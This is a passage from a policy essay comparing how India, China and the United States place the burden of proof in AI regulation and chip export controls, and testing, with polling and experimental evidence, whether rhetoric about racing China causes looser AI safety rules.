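India briefly tried the opposite default. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry advised online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Startup founders protested, and a minister said the advice was aimed at large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels warning users that a model might be unreliable. No one had yet established whether an advisory could impose such a requirement.

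In November 2025 the ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which a committee of experts had drafted. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint": "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The committee took the seven principles from a report on AI in finance for India's central bank.

Read literally, the rule only breaks ties. In the earlier threshold calculation, it would apply only when the expected harm of allowing a system equals the expected cost of restricting it. Such ties are rare when officials can measure both sides. For a new AI system they usually cannot, and an official without a good estimate may treat the sides as equal by default. The rule would then work as a presumption in favor of release, and anyone seeking a restriction would need enough evidence to break the tie. The word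 "responsible" gives officials some room to resist this, because they can ask a company to show that its innovation is responsible before the rule applies.

The guidelines also include safety and accountability among their seven principles, which they do not rank. They conclude that, given the risks the committee saw, India does not need a separate AI law and should rely first on existing laws and voluntary commitments. The guidelines, which do not bind courts or companies, present AI as a route to development and global competitiveness.

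India's government favors innovation, but it has still made binding rules where officials saw harm already happening. In February 2026 it amended its internet rules to require labels on realistic AI-generated content. It also gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an official order. As in South Korea, lawmakers found it easier to regulate deepfakes than the future abilities of AI models.

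### China's draft and final rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version, published in July, changed several of the provider's duties from guaranteeing a result to making an effort, and it no longer covered some activities at all.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
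|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is truthful, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and registration of algorithms | Every service offered to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
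| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public is not offered the service |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Retrain the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No amount of their own; other laws apply |

To establish a violation under the final rules, officials have to find that the provider's measures were inadequate, whereas one false answer from a chatbot would have been enough under the draft. Language models regularly produce false statements, so no provider could have met the draft standard, and officials could have punished any company they chose.

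Censorship and registration requirements remained. The narrower wording on registration exempts few services, since almost any public chatbot can influence opinion. Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, counts only the end of blanket licensing and of the accuracy guarantee as substantive relaxations. That list omits the exemption for research and internal use, which may matter more to developers, because a company can now train and test a model without applying to anyone until it offers the model to the public.

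China also has an agreed test for content, whereas Western proposals for approving frontier models have no agreed test. Under technical requirements from February 2024, a provider must check at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should. These thresholds cover political content, discrimination and similar matters, so a model that meets them may still be unsafe in other ways, such as by being able to help with a cyberattack.

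### Why China softened its rules

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes the leniency to competition, arguing that Beijing's permissive rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Chinese leaders also talk about AI in competitive terms. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's leadership, that AI was a strategic technology and that the country had to master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of "unprecedented" risks. The final rules do not mention any rival, and they commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security.

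Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how China makes its AI rules, gives more weight to domestic debate. Chinese scholars and companies publicly criticized the April draft, and the economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic. The internet regulator had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies co-signed the final version, including the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission. Agencies charged with promoting growth had reason to want weaker rules even without an American rival.

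The changes fit both explanations. Beijing could have dropped the accuracy guarantee simply because nobody could meet it. A government worried about falling behind would exempt research, but the exemption would also appeal to one that mainly wanted to control what the public reads. The review before release survived, although it was the requirement that most clearly caused delay. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts, because the deliberations are secret. Competition with the United States was therefore probably one reason among several, and the public record does not show how much it mattered.

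In 2025 and 2026 China added specific duties without passing a general AI law. The legislature's 2025 plan no longer included the comprehensive law that earlier government plans had mentioned. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Since January 2026 one article of the amended Cybersecurity Law has provided for both state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and stronger monitoring of AI risks. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a person to step in when a user threatens suicide.

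The table applies the five questions to the five countries.

| Question | Britain | South Korea | Japan | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Release goes ahead under existing laws | Release goes ahead, with duties for some systems | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead; innovation wins ties | No public chatbot without assessment and registration; research is exempt |
| Who brings evidence | The regulator that wants to act | The company keeps records; the ministry must find a violation | The government, which studies harms | Whoever wants a restriction | The provider |
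| How strong | Action must be needed and proportionate | Enough to show a breach of a duty | No standard, since the act allows no ban | Enough to break a tie | For content, fixed pass rates on test questions |
| Who judges | Each sector's regulator, then the courts | The science ministry, then the courts | The government, which can only advise | Existing regulators | The Cyberspace Administration |
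| How long it lasts | Until Parliament changes the law | No fines until January 2027 at the earliest | Until parliament changes the law | Until the government revises the guidelines | While the service stays registered |

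## Restrictions aimed at the rival

Most of the rules discussed so far restrict companies to protect the people who use their products. American export controls on AI chips also restrict American companies, but their purpose is to keep computing power away from China. Supporters defend the controls by citing the race with China, as others do when they oppose safety rules. The controls are therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that rivalry puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

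### What a chip exporter has to show

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Sales are therefore prohibited by default, and how hard it is for an exporter to get a license depends on the review policy that officials apply.

Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse a license, and the exporter has to persuade them that its sale is an exception. No regulation fixes how much evidence that takes. Under case-by-case review, officials start without an expectation and weigh the particular sale. If the evidence on whether a buyer would share its chips with the Chinese army is evenly balanced, the exporter is refused under a presumption of denial but might get a license under case-by-case review. Either way, it may not ship without a license.

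In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to case-by-case review for customers in China. A Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still faced a presumption of denial, so the company could get a more favorable review for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

An exporter earns the milder review by making nine certifications, with supporting data. The main ones are that:

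- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American users' chips;
- the total computing power of that chip model sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received;
- no military or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure;
- an independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves.

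At the limit, Chinese buyers would receive a third of the chips of that model shipped to China and the United States. Their allowance would stop growing once American customers switched to a newer model.

BIS expected 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials do not presume a refusal. Encryption exporters had made the same point in the 1990s. The agency estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours a year, or 17 minutes per application, which is too short to include collecting the evidence.

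The exporter has to prove a great deal about each sale, but BIS gave no evidence for the policy change itself. It wrote that the change was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and did not estimate how much the extra chips would help Chinese developers. Export law exempted the rule from the usual public comment period.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the November rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS had tried to control chips worldwide through the AI Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, officials had determined that the controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy. The rule would have divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in 18 allied and partner countries would have needed no license, most other countries could have bought limited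 amounts freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, would have stayed under the strictest controls. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced closed models.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials objected that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon. They also began to aim restrictions more narrowly at China. Officials made these changes by press release, telling staff not to enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations. That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the head of the GAO to decide whether the press release was itself a rule, which would have let Congress vote on it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

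Finding a replacement took much longer. BIS sent one to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Officials did not formally repeal most of the Diffusion Rule until November, when they issued an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public comments on it.

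Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the reported diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The rule addressed a gap that BIS had created in 2009, when it advised that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully use one in another country over the internet.

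Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a set threshold. The threshold equals about 570 chips at the top of the range that the January rule covers. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

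Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the duty by asking no questions. But to punish a seller, the government still has to show what the seller knew. The November rule removes that requirement for five countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Anyone sending advanced chips there needs a license regardless of what they know, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, in which case the seller must report the transaction. A Malaysian company building a data center in Malaysia therefore has to wait for permission that an American company building the same data center would not need.

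### Two arguments from the same race

In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) committed itself both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. These are the two competitiveness arguments about chips, and they place the burden of proof on opposite sides.

Chip sellers argue that every country that builds its AI on American chips stays tied to American suppliers, and that refusing a customer helps a competitor grow. They conclude that anyone who wants an export control should have to show that it hurts China more than it hurts American industry. Supporters of controls reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most and that it has military as well as commercial uses. They would presume that a sale arms China unless the seller shows otherwise.

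Both sides made their case on December 3, 2026, when Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the country does best when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also accepted that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That concedes much of the January rule's logic, since the rule's first certifications protect American buyers.

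Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair, also spoke of a race but said it was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Warren wanted to rein in AI development generally and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. On chips, she said she had never met an American of either party who thought the Chinese military should have American AI technology. She thus treated the case for chip controls as already won, but the case for AI regulation as one she still had to win.

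Most of the evidence concerned smuggling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang conceded people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, and he said in his statement that he believed it had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. Outsiders can test what the company believed only with its records, and Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve them.

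Both sides can cite chip smuggling as evidence. Chinese buyers probably wouldn't smuggle chips if domestic ones were as good, which suggests that the controls deny them something valuable. But smuggling also means that some chips get past the controls. Neither point settles whether legal sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers or only help them catch up. Both outcomes are predictions that nobody at the hearing could prove. In the earlier threshold calculation, sellers count the rivalry as a harm of restricting sales, while supporters of controls count it as a harm of allowing them.

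### The defense bill

Congress was close to settling the matter for the newest chips by law. In July, lawmakers had moved three measures on China into the annual defense bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Scott gave the last approval they needed on the day of the hearing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the measures:

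- The AI Overwatch Act, championed by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

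A presumption of denial leaves an applicant some chance, however small. The Blackwell ban would remove that chance regardless of the evidence about the buyer, much as the ten-year moratorium would have barred state rules regardless of the evidence for them. Senators who had heard much about Nvidia's failure to know its customers had some reason to stop relying on its certifications. But the 18-month ban would also bind exporters who have done nothing wrong.

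The GAIN AI Act, a similar measure also by Banks, had failed a year earlier. It would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the 2025 defense bill. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the effort. Weeks after the act's defeat, BIS's January rule allowed more chip sales to China on the condition that American buyers got priority.

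Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had lobbied to soften the 2026 provisions too. Negotiators eased one part of the MATCH Act. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version had banned such servicing outright.

| Question | Blackwell-class chips, current rules | H200-class chips since January 2026 | Blackwell-class chips, AI Overwatch Act |
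|---|---|---|---|
| Default | No export to China without a license | No export to China without a license | No export to China |
| Who brings evidence | The exporter | The exporter, with an outside laboratory | Nobody; no evidence would allow a sale |
| How strong | Enough to overcome a presumption of denial | Nine certifications, then officials' judgment of the particular sale | Does not arise |
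| Who judges | BIS and other agencies | BIS and other agencies | Congress, in the law itself |
| How long it lasts | Until BIS changes the policy | Until BIS changes the policy | At least 18 months |

### The proposed ban on Chinese models

Chip controls limit what Americans may sell to China. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Trump administration officials also discussed restricting Americans' use of Chinese open-weight models.

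Jensen Huang objected that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open-source AI models (Liang, 2026, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*). On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, published a letter defending open-weight models. The signers warned against "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", as quoted in an opinion piece in China's state-owned Global Times (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They also feared that such restrictions would send more users to Chinese AI systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

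That last argument works well against limits on American open models, since users could switch to Chinese ones. It works poorly against a ban on Chinese models, which would push American users away from them. The better objection to the ban is that American firms would lose cheap tools that their foreign competitors could still use. Those who signed also had an interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model. James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. They had an interest too, because they sell access to closed models that compete with the free ones.

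By calling restrictions premature, the companies put the burden of proof on the government. Officials could cite CAISI's findings on dangerous biology, but those concern misuse, and a criminal can download the weights whatever American law requires. To justify a ban on ordinary business use, supporters would need evidence of a danger to the businesses themselves, such as hidden flaws that sabotage the user's software. The companies offered a forecast about innovation but did not estimate the cost of a ban.

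The law would not necessarily demand more from the government. Since 2019 the Commerce Department has had the power to prohibit technology from a foreign adversary that poses an "unacceptable risk", and in 2024 it used that power to ban antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Officials had not shown that China had used TikTok to collect Americans' data, but the justices thought it enough that officials could reasonably infer that it might, and that the company had given no good reason to doubt this. In 1980 the Court had rejected OSHA's limit on benzene exposure, which rested on much the same kind of inference.

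Even so, the White House was still only considering the ban in late August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026).

### Foreign and domestic targets

Together these cases suggest that rivalry tends to raise the burden of proof for rules that restrict a country's own AI developers and to lower it for rules aimed at the rival. In 2026 Congress agreed to put three chip measures into a bill that it passes every year, but it could not bring a single AI safety bill to the House floor by mid-September. The clearest evidence in a legal text is the exemption in the November rule, under which two buyers with identical data centers face different burdens depending on where they are headquartered. The 1998 law on satellite exports also fits the pattern.

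Part of the asymmetry predates the AI race. Export law exempts these rules from public comment and most court review, whatever country they concern. Foreign buyers also have no vote in the United States and few constitutional rights there, so a lawmaker risks little by restricting them.

Several cases do not fit this pattern. The January rule eased a control aimed at China, and BIS gave American leadership as the reason. The administration also dropped the Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted foreigners, partly because it wanted other countries to buy American technology. In both cases a powerful American company stood to gain from the sales. The proposed ban on Chinese models met strong resistance because American companies would have had to obey it. The asymmetry therefore seems to depend less on a rule's target than on whether the rule hurts influential domestic firms. By the end of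 2026 Nvidia was losing the argument over chip controls even though they hurt its business, but only after the smuggling reports had damaged its credibility.

Rivalry has also helped the case for some domestic rules. The White House cited it to defend the model reviews in Trump's June order, but unlike export licenses, those reviews were voluntary. Proposals to require developers to protect their models from theft are a stronger exception, because they would bind American companies and the best argument for them is the danger of Chinese spies.

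## Does the framing cause the shift?

Between the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2025, the discussion moved from licensing AI companies to winning a race with China. Policy changed along with the framing, but that is weak evidence that the framing caused the change. If it did, the same lawmakers considering the same bill would have required more of companies had nobody mentioned a rival. No one can observe that counterfactual, so the evidence has to come from comparisons that approximate it.

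Something else may have changed both the framing and the law. For example, an election can bring in a party that prefers light regulation and often talks about China. Lawmakers may also decide first and pick the argument afterward. Adam Thierer wanted to reverse the burden of proof before he cited China as a reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that some Americans who promote the race story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat on purpose.

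Political language can also change a great deal without much change in policy. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics had persuaded officials to pay far more attention to social risks, but that officials mostly added those concerns to a traditional strategy for economic and military strength.

Comparisons within a single case are more useful, because less else changes:

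- In May 2026 President Trump called off an order on model reviews, citing the American lead over China, and 12 days later signed a nearly identical one with a much shorter review.
- In 1999 Senator John Kerry said he had changed his mind about encryption exports and cited a new count of foreign products.
- In South Korea, a clause to permit AI products first and regulate them later failed twice, although its supporters had cited foreign competition.

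The first two suggest that rivalry can move a decision, though in Trump's case it did not move the legal burden of proof.

### Five other explanations

Each of the other explanations predicts something that the framing alone does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of party control in January 2025 | Rules weaken from 2025, along party lines | Republicans proposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year | A Democratic governor vetoed California's safety bill in 2024, and the Trump administration turned to model reviews in 2026 |
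| Company lobbying | Rules weaken when they hurt influential domestic firms, whether or not anyone mentions a rival | The government eased controls on Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026 | Nvidia also lobbied against the chip measures that Congress later put in its defense bill |
| General dislike of regulation | The same people oppose rules in fields without a serious rival | Congress limited passenger safety rules for spaceflight in 2004, when no foreign country was ready to take the business | Many opponents of AI rules support strict export controls |
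| Slow growth in Europe | The EU eases many laws at once | The European Commission also proposed to loosen companies' sustainability duties | The EU kept its duties for the largest AI models on schedule |
| Visible incidents | Rules tighten after a public failure, even if talk of a race continues | The strongest American bills followed Claude Mythos and a hack by OpenAI's models | The fatal SpaceShipTwo crash in 2014 led to no new rule |

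Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the evidence for lobbying and incidents seems strongest in the United States. Incidents explain the 2026 turn toward stricter rules better than the framing does, because politicians kept talking about the race while they proposed those rules. In January 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the country was in an AI arms race with China, and Roll Call described the remark as routine.

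Senators on both sides of the AI regulation debate used the competitiveness argument, so it cannot explain why they disagreed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that at the May 2025 hearing Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Cruz wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and Cantwell led the effort against that plan. Cruz and Josh Hawley also heard the same argument but moved in opposite directions, Cruz away from even mild standards and Hawley toward mandatory government tests. The framing could still have pushed both parties in one direction, but it did not determine any particular senator's position.

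The gap between the parties on AI regulation predates the 2025 change of control. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT. Majorities in both parties thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but 67 percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to. A Republican Congress would therefore probably have been gentler on AI companies even without arguments about competition with China. It would also have been more open to lobbying, and technology companies already supplied many of the witnesses in the hearings that Leach studied.

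The same study describes lawmakers removing a burden of proof with no rival involved. In 2019 an Idaho Republican proposed requiring proof that software for deciding which defendants to release before trial was free of bias. Opponents called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor then shifted emphasis from bias to transparency, and lawmakers replaced the required proof with public access to the software's documentation. The amended bill passed unanimously. In the terms used for AI developers, lawmakers removed the burden of proof and left a burden of production because of doubt about the harm.

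### What voters choose

If the framing works by persuading voters, support for safety rules should fall when a pollster mentions the rival. It does fall, but usually not enough to change which side has more support.

The polling firm Change Research put the choice to voters most directly when it asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026), the firm's head of product, reported that a majority did and that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it, but gave no percentages for that question.

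Change Research did publish figures for its March 2025 poll, in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025). In that poll, 62 percent wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation", and 20 percent preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness. That question did not name China. In a separate question, 65 percent called keeping the lead over China a worthwhile goal, including 53 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans. Change Research recruited the 2,299 respondents through social media advertisements and text messages, which may miss people who ignore both.

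The best evidence that mentioning a rival shifts opinion comes from an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative advocacy group. At first, 66 percent of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent preferred policies that allow it. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50 percent preferred limits and 33 percent preferred to allow rapid development. Limits still led, but by 17 points instead of 47. The group advises readers that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", so it had a reason to look for this effect. People who answer the same question twice in one survey may also guess that the pollster expects a different answer.

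An earlier experiment found less movement. In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about an AI arms race. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes three messages:

- the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official;
- the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
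- the same warning about war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good.

Respondents then rated two statements, one for more military AI investment and one for cooperation with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantages. The message about staying ahead had no clear effect on either. Only the Musk message did, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. The Hawking message carried the same warning and changed little, so it is hard to say why the Musk message had an effect.

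The GovAI experiment is weaker evidence against a framing effect than it looks. All participants, including those who got no message, first read that "an AI arms race is beginning", so the experiment measured the effect of an extra message on people who had already heard about the race. The researchers also asked about weapons and cooperation, not about who should have to justify a safety rule.

Other polls measure how much people care about leading in AI, but not what they would give up for it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. RAND paid for the work from its own income and donations. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43 percent called leadership extremely or very important,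 including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Three times as many people thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, although American models have led since 2023. Many voters therefore already believe the warning in the competitiveness framing, and majorities in other polls still want rules.

Some of those polls had sponsors with an interest in the results. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on one commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants copyright protection from AI companies. The poll compared the popularity of separate statements, which is a weaker test than making people choose between them.

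### Safety, innovation and proof

The largest experiment did not mention a rival. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

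People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60 percent of the time. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and China had the weakest, which was not statistically significant. Yet China has much stricter pre-release rules than the United States, so national policy does not simply follow public opinion in either country.

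Two American surveys address the burden of proof more directly. In the first, the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Maryland team asked 1,202 adults about a plan to require AI programs to pass a test before companies could use them for decisions such as hiring and lending. Respondents read five arguments for the plan and five against, none of which mentioned a foreign rival. Sixty percent found it convincing that government "should only intervene when there is clear evidence that a problem has occurred", but 79 percent of all respondents and 84 percent of Republicans ended up favoring the plan.

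People can evidently find the case for permissionless innovation reasonable and still want companies to provide evidence first. The questionnaire compared the plan to drug testing, which probably increased support for it. The questionnaire's one argument about rivals concerned a proposed treaty to ban autonomous weapons and included the advantage that countries would gain by cheating. Sixty percent found it convincing, compared with 59 to 69 percent for the five arguments against testing AI programs, so mentioning rivals did not obviously make an argument more convincing.

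The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and questions that ask people to agree or disagree tend to attract agreement. In its other questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording. The institute polled in the week after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, and voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65 percent to 22.

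Polls that don't mention a rival find similar support for rules. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The parties differ more when a question concerns other countries. A May 2026 Fox News poll found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone.

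Voters might also see less of a trade-off between testing and keeping up with China if pollsters mentioned China's own testing rules, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes.

### Officials and voters

Most voters choose safety even when they hear about the rival, so the framing probably does not work mainly through public opinion. It could influence officials directly, or officials could use it to explain decisions they made for other reasons.

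Race language apparently spread in Congress without a push from the public. Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. The share of congressional AI tweets that mentioned competition between countries rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Public tweets about AI in general predicted what members posted, but public tweets about competition did not. Mentions of ethical concerns rose even faster in Congress, to about half of its AI tweets, so talk of rivalry did not crowd out talk of harm in those years. People who tweet about AI are not a representative sample of the public, and Schiff cautions that the method cannot establish cause.

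The only large experiment on American legislators found that stories about competition with China engaged them no more than stories about ethical harm. In late 2021, two researchers worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. Some emails told an economic story about growing competition between the United States and China, and others told an ethical one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers counted who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, stories raised engagement by about a third over a plain email, and the economic and ethical versions did equally well in both parties. Clicks and sign-ups show interest in a subject, though, and legislators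 who read about China may or may not vote differently.

Officials may also be easier to move than voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and most lawmakers belong to that group. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as susceptible to framing as ordinary citizens were, and more inclined to stick with whatever option the researchers presented as the status quo. None of the tasks concerned AI, but if this tendency carries over, persuading legislators that free release is the status quo would achieve much of what reversing the burden of proof would.

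Legislators can also ignore a popular view if few people vote on it. AI seems to have decided few races in November 2026, so members of Congress could side with companies on safety rules with little electoral risk and cite China as the reason. That would be as consistent with the polls as if the argument about China had persuaded them.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could get much closer to an answer by comparing drafts, as in the Idaho case but on a larger scale. They would collect every version of each AI bill in Congress and the state legislatures since 2019, along with the hearings and floor debates between versions. One team would apply the five questions to each draft without seeing the debates, noting any change in the default, the duty to bring evidence or the standard of proof. A second team, without seeing the drafts, would mark each time someone cited a rival or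 objected to a bill's cost or vagueness. The framing would look like a cause if drafts moved the burden toward the government more often after someone cited a rival than after other objections.

The comparison would need several safeguards:

- Researchers should check what each speaker had said and voted for before mentioning China, to catch arguments that came after the decision.
- They should include bills on governments' own use of AI, such as bail software. A foreign rival gains little from those, so if citing one goes with weaker drafts there too, the talk is probably decoration.
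- They should record lobbying, party control and recent incidents for each bill.

Sudden shocks to the rivalry would help answer this question, but the obvious ones coincided with other events that could also explain a shift. DeepSeek released R1 in the month that Trump took office, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the month that the public learned of the hack by OpenAI's models. Researchers could partly solve the first problem by comparing bills pending just before and just after R1's release in state legislatures whose party control did not change in January 2025.

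Researchers could test the argument more cleanly by sending legislators the same bill summary with an objection about China, an objection about cost or no objection, chosen at random. They would then ask how much evidence a company should provide before release. Getting enough responses would be difficult, since only about 2 percent of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part. If 129 people were split into three groups of 43, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, and the polls found no effect that large.

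Roll-call votes could show whether legislators go against their constituents' views when they cite the AI race. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 state laws with majority opinion in each legislator's district. Researchers could do the same for AI bills if pollsters asked about them in each district. Most of the votes would come from state legislatures, because Congress has held very few on AI safety.

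Even a good study of drafts and votes would miss private persuasion. One of the clearest signs that the argument about China changed a decision in 2026 is David Sacks's reported phone call to the president, which left no draft or transcript to code.
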